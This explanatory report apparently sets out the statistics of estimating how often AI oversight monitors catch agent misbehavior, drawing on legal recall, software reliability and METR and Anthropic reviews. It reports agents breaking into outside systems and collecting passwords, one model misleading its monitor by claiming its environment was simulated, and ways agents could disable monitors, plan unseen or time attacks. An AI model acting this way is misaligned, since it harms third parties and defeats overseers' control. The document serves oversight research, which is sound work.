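To support a claimed catch rate of 90%, the reviewers would have to rule out seven or more misses, since 60 catches and seven misses give a rate just below 90%. If there were seven misses and the reviewers read a random share *f* of the unflagged transcripts, they would see none of the seven with probability (1 − *f*)^7, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 35%.

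| Catch rate to show | Misses allowed | Unflagged transcripts to read, if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 48,000 |
| 80% | 15 | 171,000 |
| 90% | 6 | 348,000 |
| 95% | 3 | 527,000 |

Anthropic's human reviewers examine roughly 50 transcripts a week. At that rate, reviewing the original 3,000 would take more than a year, and reviewing the 348,000 would take more than 130 years.

The share of unflagged transcripts that must be reviewed depends on how many misses the claim allows, not on the size of the log. An audit therefore needs far fewer reviews if the evaluator can limit the claim to a smaller set of transcripts where misbehavior is more common. If the same 1,000 flags and 60 catches came from 20,000 transcripts of high-risk work, claiming a 90% catch rate on that work alone would take about 6,600 reviews, all finding no misbehavior.

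### Reading more where scores are higher

Reviewers can also sample more heavily from the unflagged transcripts with the highest monitor scores. Suppose the monitor missed 40 episodes, of which 36 are among the 9,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts and four are among the other 990,000. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged transcripts would contain 0.12 misses on average. If the reviewers instead read 2,000 of the high-scoring transcripts and 1,000 of the rest, they would find about eight.

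They then weight the missed episodes they found, as in the correction for verification bias. Each one found among the high-scoring transcripts counts as 9,000/2,000, or 4.5, misses, so the eight they found represent an estimated 36 misses. The estimated catch rate is 60/(60 + 36), or about 63%, close to the true 60%.

This estimate leaves out the four low-scoring misses, and the reviewers have only a 0.4% chance of seeing any of them. If they did see one, it would count as 990 misses and the estimate would fall to about 6%. The lower bound is also worse than with a simple random sample. Even if the reviewers find no misses in the 1,000 low-scoring transcripts they read, the full 990,000 could contain about 2,960, so the catch rate could be as low as 2%, compared with 6% for the simple random sample. Stratified sampling gives a better estimate if misses are concentrated near the threshold,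 but a bound that does not assume this still depends on how many low-scoring transcripts the reviewers read.

The assumption is least safe for misbehavior that the monitor does not recognize at all. METR's monitor gave the agent that altered the clock a score of 0, and Gemini scored Kezendirane's unnamed exploit at 0.10 or below. Evaluators can reduce this problem if they group transcripts by something other than the monitor's score, such as whether the agent had access to sensitive systems.

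*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an audit of this kind, which estimated how many violations an automated scanner caught in agents' transcripts. The researchers expected a random sample to contain very few violations, so they aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. Even so, they struggled to reach their target of 100 verified violations, and their intervals for the catch rate were wide.

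### Recall intervals from legal document review

Lawyers had this problem before AI developers did. In a lawsuit, one side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones, and the other side wants to know what share of the relevant documents the search found. Lawyers estimate this share, called recall, by reading a sample of the retrieved documents and a sample of the unretrieved ones.

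Webber compared nine ways of computing a confidence interval for recall, using 1,000 artificial document collections for each of three scenarios and 1,000 samples from each collection. In the scenario modelled on legal searches, one nominal 95% interval treated the relevant documents found as a single binomial sample, ignoring the different rates at which reviewers sample the two groups. It contained the true recall only 70% of the time. A normal approximation that accounts for the rates did so 86% of the time.

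The method that Webber recommends reached 95%. It works as follows:

1. For each group, start from a prior worth half an imaginary relevant document and half an imaginary irrelevant one, then update it with the documents that reviewers read.
2. Draw a plausible total number of relevant documents for each group from the updated distributions, and compute the recall that these two totals imply.
3. Repeat the draw 40,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results. If the reviewers found nothing relevant among the unretrieved documents, set the upper end to 100%.

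The choice of method can change the conclusion. In a 2009 exercise run by TREC, a series of public tests of search systems, one team had an estimated recall of 86.5% on one topic. The normal approximation gave an interval of 83% to 90%, while Webber's method gave 62% to 88%. Webber attributes such differences mainly to the documents that no team retrieved. Reviewers checked only a small share of these and found few or no relevant ones. Under the normal approximation, that result counts as strong evidence that few exist.

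For the million transcripts, the normal approximation would give an interval of zero width at 100%. A Bayesian method gives a sensible width, but after a clean review the answer depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior for the unflagged transcripts | Median catch rate | 95% probability that the rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (one imaginary miss) | 21% | 6% |
| Webber's (half an imaginary miss) | 44% | 9% |

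Adding half an imaginary miss doubles the median. Webber's legal scenario covered collections in which at least 0.3% of documents were relevant, far more than the roughly 0.01% of transcripts that contain misbehavior if the monitor missed 40 episodes. The method's good coverage in that scenario doesn't guarantee good coverage for logs in which misbehavior is this rare, so a safety claim should rest on the lower of the two bounds, which agrees with the zero-miss calculation.

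Webber also found that it is usually better to draw most of the sample from the unretrieved documents. Drawing 80% of a sample of 5,000 from them produced nearly the narrowest intervals across a range of search qualities. Most companies do the opposite with their monitors and mainly read flagged activity.

These calculations assume that reviewers label every transcript correctly. Mislabelling one harmless transcript as misbehavior would lower the estimate in the example from 100% to 15%, so a second person should check every apparent miss. Reviewers may also overlook misbehavior. If they overlook a larger share of the misbehavior the monitor missed than of the misbehavior it flagged, which is likely, the estimated catch rate will be too high.

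### Two monitors and their overlap

Capture-recapture can estimate the number of misbehavior episodes in a log using two monitors, without a random audit of unflagged transcripts. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many of a second catch carry marks.

Suppose reviewers confirm 40 episodes flagged by monitor A and 30 flagged by monitor B, with 24 in both sets:

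| | B flagged | B missed |
|---|---|---|
| A flagged | 24 | 16 |
| A missed | 6 | unknown |

A caught 24 of B's 30 finds, or 80%. If the monitors' results are independent, A should also have caught about 80% of all misbehavior. Its 40 finds then imply 50 episodes in total:

40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two monitors found 46 different episodes, so only about four would have escaped both. If the 30 episodes B found are a random sample of all misbehavior, the lower bound on A's catch rate is 64%, compared with 6% from the random audit.

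Most of this apparent gain comes from the assumption of independence. Suppose the log contains 100 episodes, half of which neither monitor can detect. Of the other 50, A catches 40, B catches 30, and both catch 24. These counts are the same as before, but A's true catch rate is 40% instead of 80%. Reading 3,000 random transcripts that neither monitor had flagged would have only about a 14% chance of revealing any of the 50 hidden episodes.

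The bias is smaller when the shared weakness is only partial. Let *a* and *b* be the two monitors' average catch rates and *c* the covariance between their chances of catching the same episode. If there are *N* episodes in total, the expected overlap is *N*(*ab* + *c*), so the estimated total is about

*N* × *ab* / (*ab* + *c*)

If both monitors do well on blatant episodes and badly on subtle ones, *c* is positive and the estimated total is too low. For example, suppose half of 100 episodes are blatant and half are subtle. A catches 70% of the blatant episodes, B catches 50% of them, and each monitor catches 10% of the subtle ones. A again finds 40 episodes and B finds 30, with 18 found by both. The estimated total is then 67, and A appears to catch 60% of misbehavior when it actually catches 40%.

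Two monitors built on similar language models, reading the same transcripts with similar prompts, would probably have such shared weaknesses. A probe and an action monitor may have fewer, since they use different evidence. If each tends to catch what the other misses, *c* can be negative, and the method then underestimates their catch rates. The evaluator cannot determine the sign of *c* from the overlap alone, because the three known counts are just enough to estimate the total and the two catch rates. Webber calls independence between two searches an unrealistic assumption, and notes that stronger assumptions give tighter bounds but leave uncertainty about whether those assumptions hold.

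OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employee reports also provides two overlapping sources, and applying the formula to them gives an estimate of zero episodes missed by the monitor. GovAI's objection that employees may notice only obvious misbehavior applies to this estimate too. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI also says that no real conversation triggered the monitor's highest severity level in five months and tens of millions of coding runs. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many of them from deliberate red-teaming. A monitor that could not recognize severe cases would also have raised no highest-level alerts, so interpreting this result requires separate evidence about the catch rate.

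### Anthropic's search for incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the largest published search of this kind, a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on July 23, 2026, and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. In four of the six runs, the model attacked the same company.

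The six runs were about one in every 23,500. A small audit would probably miss serious incidents this rare, since a random sample of 3,000 runs would have had only a 12% chance of including any of the six.

To move quickly, Anthropic relied on AI agents to search for transcripts in its first review, and the search missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR's independent investigation. Scanning them revealed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered a third party's machine and collected passwords.

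Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and sub-agents. It first selected the 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

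These four catches give a lower bound of 47%, but the same partner built all four evaluations, and if the incidents therefore count as a single test, the bound falls to 5%. Anthropic also designed the search after studying the incidents, and all four had left the traces of internet access that the first stage selects for. The search therefore had an advantage on these cases that it would not have on an unfamiliar one, as a monitor does when a developer patches it and retests it on its old misses.

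A random audit could do little to improve the bound. The first stage set aside about 472 million transcripts, and if humans reviewed 3,000 of them and found no incidents, about 471,000 could still contain one. A better argument for the first stage is that an agent can hardly attack an outside system without using its address, which will usually appear in the log. This does not cover misbehavior that never leaves the company's own systems, such as sabotage of internal code. It also does not establish how well Claude judged the 9.2 million transcripts in the second stage.

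### Never scanned, or scanned and missed

The January incident escaped the first review because Anthropic had not included its transcript. This was a serious failure of coverage, but it provides no evidence about how well the review would have judged the transcript if it had been included. A monitor's catch rate applies only to what it reads. If a company scans a random share *s* of transcripts and its monitor catches a share *p* of the misbehavior in them, the share of all misbehavior that it detects is

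*s* × *p*

If the company scans 20% of transcripts and its monitor catches 90% of the misbehavior in them, it detects 18% of all misbehavior. A perfect monitor would raise this to 20%, while scanning every transcript with the existing monitor would raise it to 90%.

Limited coverage probably explains much of the delay in finding the first three incidents too. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews only afterward, on a sample of evaluation transcripts. To find out whether wider coverage would have been enough, Anthropic ran part of its offline monitoring pipeline on the three incidents. The monitor would have flagged two of them. In the third, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry while arguing in its reasoning that its environment was simulated. This reasoning misled the monitor, which flagged only about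 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% with it removed.

At least one incident would probably have gone undetected even with full coverage. Two catches in three incidents show only that the catch rate is probably at least 14%. One of those catches, involving the internal research model, happened only because the model eventually noticed and described the harm it had done.

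Rep. Casar's office had asked Anthropic which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A reader needs the first answer to interpret the second, because a finding of no further incidents applies only to the selected transcripts.

Sampling also limits what a company can conclude when a monitor finds nothing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's sampling rates range from full coverage of some agent traffic down to 0.02%, inconsistently applied, for the least monitored kind. If a company samples actions independently, the number of harmful actions that could have occurred without the monitor reading any of them is:

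| Share of actions sampled | Harmful actions that could all go unread, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 25% | 10 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| 0.02% | about 15,000 |

Even a perfect monitor would have these limits. When it does find harmful actions, the company should divide the count by the sampling rate, as in a stratified audit. Four harmful actions found in traffic sampled at 25% represent about 16, while one found in traffic sampled at 0.2% represents about 500. The second kind of traffic therefore accounts for about 97% of the estimated total, even though it produced only one of the five finds.

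A company that has kept its old logs can scan them later, as Anthropic did after a different failure. For nearly a year, a setting had switched off both the filters for harmful biological content and the logging of their flags in conversations with outside contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan the contractors' messages, and the scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from red-teaming, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in those 62. With no confirmed misuse among the flags, *F* is zero. The catch rate would then be zero if the scan had missed even one case, and undefined if there was no misuse to find. To learn how well the scan worked, Anthropic would need to test it on transcripts it already knew were harmful.

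## What small samples can show about rare catastrophic actions

If a monitor catches all 59 of its test episodes, the result supports a catch rate of at least 95% on episodes like those in the test. To conclude that the monitor would also catch an agent trying to steal its own weights or sabotage safety research, a developer needs several further assumptions, and running more episodes of the same kind does little to support them.

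### The premises of the argument

| Premise | What the test episodes can show |
|---|---|
| The monitor catches enough of the tested kinds of misbehavior | A lower bound, such as 95% after 59 catches in 59 |
| Catastrophic attempts are exchangeable with the test episodes | Misses on an unfamiliar kind count against this, but catches on familiar kinds cannot confirm it |
| The monitor and the agent are the same as during the test | Nothing about later versions |
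| A flag leads to a timely response | Nothing, unless the test runs the whole process up to the response |

Episodes are exchangeable if reordering them would not change the probability of any pattern of catches and misses. In practice, this means nothing the evaluator knows about a catastrophic attempt makes a miss more likely than in the test. This is implausible for an agent that saves its most harmful actions for when it expects to escape notice.

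New versions of an agent can also be harder to catch. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that, when told to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at it than earlier models. Anthropic later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's performance. But if the finding is even partly right, a catch rate measured on an older model's sabotage would be too high for the newer one.

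An agent attempting a catastrophic action may begin by tampering with the monitor. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the company's monitoring. If the monitor was running throughout every test episode, the results give no information about an agent that starts by switching it off.

A flag also has to arrive in time to prevent harm. Offline monitoring reads transcripts after the agent has acted, which may be soon enough to remove a backdoor from code but too late to stop a theft of model weights. If a monitor flags 95% of attempts and staff respond before the damage in half of the flagged cases, damage is prevented in less than half of all attempts.

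Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a way to include such doubts in the total. The assessor estimates the probability that an assumption holds, and assumes that the system fails whenever it does not. If A is the probability that all the untested premises hold, and m is the miss rate when they do, the worst-case chance of failing to stop an attempt is

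(1 − A) + A × m

| Probability that the premises hold | Miss rate of 5% (59 clean episodes) | Miss rate of 1% (299 clean episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24% | 21% |
| 95% | 10% | 6% |
| 99% | 6% | 2% |

These figures treat the upper bound on the miss rate as if it were the true rate. A developer who starts in the top left corner gains three percentage points by running five times as many test episodes, and 14 points from evidence that raises the probability of the premises from 80% to 95%.

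### From a catch rate to a risk

Even if every assumption holds, a 95% catch rate leaves a large chance of a miss when an agent tries many times. The monitor catches all of 20 independent attempts with probability 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one miss is 64%. With a 99% catch rate, that chance is 18%.

The chance of at least one miss is lower if a single weakness causes every miss. Suppose the agent uses the same strategy for all 20 attempts, and the monitor always misses 5% of strategies and always catches the rest. The chance of at least one miss is then only 5%, but when it happens the monitor misses all 20 attempts. The expected number of misses is still one, the same as if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of being missed.

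If a single success is catastrophic and the developer keeps running the agent after catching it, independent misses are much worse than a single weakness, with a 64% chance of at least one miss compared with 5%. If the developer instead shuts the agent down at the first catch, a miss can happen only if the monitor misses the first attempt, which has a 5% chance. The expected number of misses then falls from 1 to about 0.05. Shutdown does not help against a single weakness, because the developer never sees a catch. It is also realistic only for severe behavior. All five models in AISI's study tried to cheat, so a developer who shut down every agent that did so could not have used any of them.

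The total risk also depends on how often the agent tries. If attempts occur independently at an average rate of λ per year and the monitor catches a share p of them, the chance of at least one missed attempt in a year is

1 − e^(−λ(1 − p))

| Average rate of attempts | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 95% | Catch rate 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per century | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| One per year | 39% | 5% | 1% |
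| 20 per year | Over 99.9% | 63% | 18% |

A poor monitor on an agent that attempts a catastrophic action once a century leaves less risk than an excellent monitor on an agent that attempts one every year. Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 relies heavily on attempts being rare. Of the four general claims METR examined, three are about the model's goals: that training was unlikely to produce dangerous ones, that tests found none, and that the model could not have hidden them. The fourth relies on monitoring to guard against harmful actions.

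A developer who cites a year without severe flags as evidence that attempts are rare also needs to give the monitor's catch rate, p. If the monitor read everything and flagged no attempts, the expected number of attempts in that year is at most about 3/p, with 95% confidence. At a catch rate of 95%, this bound is 3.2 attempts, of which the monitor would miss 0.16 on average. At a catch rate of 37%, it is 8.1 attempts, of which the monitor would miss 5.1 on average.

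### No catastrophic examples

If a monitor catches three catastrophic actions out of three, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its catch rate for such actions is 37%, since 0.05^(1/3) is 0.37. With no catastrophic examples, the test gives no direct estimate of that rate, and the confidence interval runs from 0% to 100%. A Bayesian evaluator's posterior is then the same as the prior, unless the evaluator treats results on milder misbehavior as evidence.

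Whether those results should count depends on whether severe actions are easier or harder to notice than mild ones. A monitor responds to what the agent writes and does, not to how severe the consequences would be. The eight routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's report differ widely in how easy they are to notice. An agent that copies itself out of the company has to move very large files and find somewhere to run, which should leave many traces. A backdoor may take only a few lines of code. An agent that does slightly worse safety research across hundreds of tasks may never produce an episode that looks worse than an honest mistake.

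Severe actions may need more planning, which would give a reasoning-trace monitor more to read. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a researcher took the place of an AI model inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also been reading his notes and brainstorming, they would have caught him almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same because they must do much of their planning in text that a monitor can read.

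This protection is weaker if the agent can plan without writing out its reasoning. In its March review, METR cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitoring competently with their reasoning turned off.

An agent can also choose when to act. Suppose it has 100 opportunities for a severe action, and the monitor would catch it in 95 of them. If the agent identifies and takes all five opportunities that the monitor would miss, but also takes five that it wrongly expects the monitor to miss, the monitor catches only half of its ten attempts. Careless reward hacking is probably less selective, so a catch rate measured on it would overstate how often the monitor catches attempts like these.

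An evaluator can at least report how much the estimated catch rate for severe actions depends on the assumed difference from mild ones. If a monitor catches 95% of mild misbehavior, it would catch 66% of severe actions if the odds of a miss were ten times higher for them, and 99.5% if the odds were ten times lower. The evaluator can't tell which is the case from mild episodes alone, however many are sampled.

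### Two monitors and their joint miss rate

Developers often point out that a catastrophic action would have to get past several layers of protection, but the miss rates of those layers can be multiplied only if their misses are independent. Suppose two monitors each caught all of the same 59 test episodes, so that each has a miss rate of at most 5%. If their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is at most 0.25%. Without that assumption, the 59 episodes bound the joint miss rate at about 5%, the same as for one monitor alone. Showing directly that the joint miss rate is at most 0.25% would take 1,197 episodes with no joint miss.

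Testing the monitors on separate sets of 59 episodes would give a better bound of 2.5%. An episode that gets past both monitors would count as a miss in either test, so the evaluator effectively has 118 chances to find one.

Engineers once hoped to make software extremely reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining their outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson tested the idea with 27 versions and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli (1993) report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

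Littlewood and Strigini explain why even software versions with nothing in common can fail together. Some inputs are hard for every version, so a failure by one version suggests that the input is hard and that another version is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose 10% of misbehavior is hard to detect, and each of two monitors independently misses half of it but catches everything else. Each monitor has a miss rate of 5%, but together they miss 2.5% of misbehavior, ten times the 0.25% found by multiplying their miss rates.

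Observing no joint misses does not establish that misses are independent. Butler and Finelli consider software versions that each fail about once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate the failure rate of a three-version system at 3 in 100 million per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

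METR points out that a prompt or signal that triggers misbehavior in an agent might also work on a monitor built on the same language model. It recommends using several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people checking their judgments. This should reduce shared misses, but may not eliminate them.

Multiplying probabilities across layers is easier to justify when one layer is simple enough that it may have no faults. Suppose a language-model monitor misses 5% of attempts to send weights out of the company, and a simple network rule has a 90% chance of blocking every such transfer. Whether the rule has a fault doesn't depend on which attempt the agent makes. In the worst case, a faulty rule blocks nothing, so the chance that an attempt gets past both layers is at most 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. The calculation also requires that the reasons for doubting the rule are unrelated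 to the reasons for doubting the monitor. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) mentions this kind of asymmetric design as one where evidence that a component is fault-free has definite advantages.

### The limits of reliability testing

Safety requirements for aircraft software often allow a failure probability of about one in a billion for a flight of several hours. Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test a system that just met such a requirement on ten-hour flights before seeing a single failure:

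| Copies tested at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fixing each fault as it appears does not help enough. In one experiment, removing six bugs reduced a program's probability of failure on each input from 98% to under 0.1%. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

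Frequent faults tend to appear before rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation. A developer who patches a monitor after every miss can likewise expect to fix the common blind spots first and to take longer to find each remaining one.

A clean record also proves little about future reliability. If an engineer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is only a 50:50 chance that it will run for another 1,000. Similarly, under a uniform prior, the monitor that caught 30 of 30 episodes has a 51% chance of catching all of the next 30. A much more confident forecast has to come mostly from prior knowledge.

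Monitors have one advantage over flight software, which may have to process ten inputs a second, all correctly. A monitor only has to recognize a catastrophic attempt when one occurs, much like the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, for which engineers specify a probability of failure on each demand. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing it to even their aircraft requirement would take only 16 days.

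If a developer expects one attempt a year and accepts a 0.1% annual chance of missing it, about 3,000 independent episodes with no misses would be enough. Running that many is quick by software-testing standards, but finding 3,000 independent examples that resemble a catastrophic attempt is hard, because a red team may have only a few dozen strategies.

The later article by Littlewood and Strigini describes a similar shift in conventional software. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the testing equipment and the program that evaluates the results matter more. If there is a 1% chance that a test would record every miss as a catch, no number of clean episodes can reduce the worst-case chance of a miss below 1%. They also say that the numerical limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the required confidence, and they reject the single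 limit for all software that other authors often attribute to them.

Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, although doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. He warns that where quantification is possible, merely following a standard could mean missing opportunities to reduce risk. This supports measuring monitors' catch rates on known strategies, even though the results cannot settle how well monitors would catch catastrophic actions.

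### Safety arguments, mechanisms and hard tests

If testing alone is not enough, a developer can combine it with other evidence in a structured safety argument, stating a claim, dividing it into smaller ones and giving evidence for each. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) used such an argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* to conclude that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report* called this the first time a model developer had made something like a safety case. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 report formalizes the company's model of misalignment risk.

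This structure makes it easier to find the weak premise but does not supply missing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good development record with a long clean test supports only a slightly stronger claim than either would alone. For example, if five earlier monitors built with the same method all met their targets, an evaluator with no other knowledge would give the next one a 6 in 7 chance of doing so, which is far from the near-certainty needed for a claim about catastrophes.

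Evidence about mechanism can support broader conclusions than a small sample can, because it can cover actions that nobody has tested. If an agent can reach the internet only through one gateway that records every transfer, the developer has reason to expect even a new kind of theft to leave a trace. But a proof about the gateway relies on a description of the system, which may omit a second route to the internet. Anthropic uses a less certain mechanism when it argues that Claude Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down. METR agreed with the overall claim but found that Anthropic's section lacked direct measurements of this ability under training designed to bring it out.

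Evaluators can also work around the shortage of catastrophic examples by making tests deliberately hard. If every real attempt would be at least as easy to catch as the test episodes, the catch rate on the test is a lower bound on the catch rate for real attempts, even though test episodes and real attempts are not exchangeable.

The reasoning requires a scale of difficulty that applies to every attempt. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually lacks one, because it fails under particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress. Monitors have the same problem. Gemini missed Kezendirane's third exploit even though it usually noticed the extra work, so subtlety did not cause the misses. A monitor that catches very stealthy versions of familiar attacks may therefore miss an obvious version of an unfamiliar one.

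A hard test is more informative when the monitor fails than when it passes. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, however few attacks the red team tried. A test with no successful attacks is stronger evidence that the monitor works if the red team knew how it worked, had plenty of time and had beaten similar monitors before. Even then, it is weak evidence about how the monitor would do against attackers with abilities that the red team lacked.

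### Forecasting rare behavior from extreme values

Hydrologists use extreme-value statistics to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies this idea to language models. A query that produced a safe response might still produce a harmful one once in 10,000 tries. The paper calls the chance of a harmful response the query's elicitation probability, and estimates it by sampling many responses or from the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful output.

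They then convert each elicitation probability, q, to a score of −log(−log q). Extreme-value theory suggests that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a larger number of queries.

For example, suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. On this line, −log q shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in the number of queries:

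| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of the risk across 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Other forecasts covered how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying answers to multiple-choice questions. When no tested prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the forecast frequency of such prompts was typically wrong by a factor of about 11. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000.

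These are good results for events that the test never produced. But the forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude, and a multiple-choice answer may not predict what an agent does during real work. The ten highest scores also vary from test to test, and Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates for individual forecasts.

The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, so it can fail if an agent recognizes tests and behaves differently in them. Even an agent that can't recognize tests, if it misbehaved in one run in 100,000, would have a 99% chance of showing no misbehavior in 1,000 test runs and would almost certainly misbehave at least once in a million real ones. Anthropic tried to measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 could deliberately fail this rarely. According to METR, the model performed poorly, but Anthropic had little confidence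 in the result because the company had not drawn out the model's full ability.

Even an accurate forecast would give only λ, the rate of attempts, and not whether a monitor catches them. A tenfold error in λ would also change the expected number of missed attempts tenfold. An evaluator could try to adapt the method by estimating each test episode's chance of escaping the monitor and extrapolating from the highest values. But with 30 misbehavior episodes, the ten highest values are a third of the sample, too large a share to represent the extreme tail. They would also come from the tested strategies, so the forecast would not apply to new ones.

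### METR's reviews of monitoring evidence

In its March review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak. It listed no objection to the number of episodes behind any catch rate, and its concerns about monitoring were mostly about the other premises. It recommended increasing monitoring coverage of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%, and having red teams attack the monitoring and code-review processes.

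METR also questioned whether test episodes resembled real ones. Anthropic had run several small tests of whether Claude, acting as a monitor, would overlook bad behavior by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. METR expected models to recognize such scenarios as artificial, in which case a larger sample would add little. METR noted that Anthropic's tests had missed some mild misbehavior by the model, so they might have missed other kinds, including more severe ones.

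An earlier draft of Anthropic's report argued that staff or monitors would notice if information that causes misalignment spread between copies of the model. METR asked Anthropic to separate the claim that it would catch a large spread from the claim that a spread it failed to catch would not be catastrophic. A catch rate is evidence only for the claim that Anthropic would catch a large spread.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust, and expected the robustness they could achieve to increase substantially within months. Monitoring evidence mainly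 concerns opportunity, so the reassurance in this conclusion comes from the agents' limited means and could disappear as agents improve.

In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR also reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. According to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

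These reviews depend on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the March review, and any company could have left the pilot for the Frontier Risk Report without public notice. Even so, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on that subject.

METR also said it would have been less confident in its March agreement if Claude Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. According to the newsletter savvymonk, Anthropic had almost no monitoring for sabotage in outside use beyond voluntary reports, so a lack of known incidents was weak evidence that none had occurred. When METR wrote its review, Anthropic did not yet know about the January break-in by an early version of the same model.
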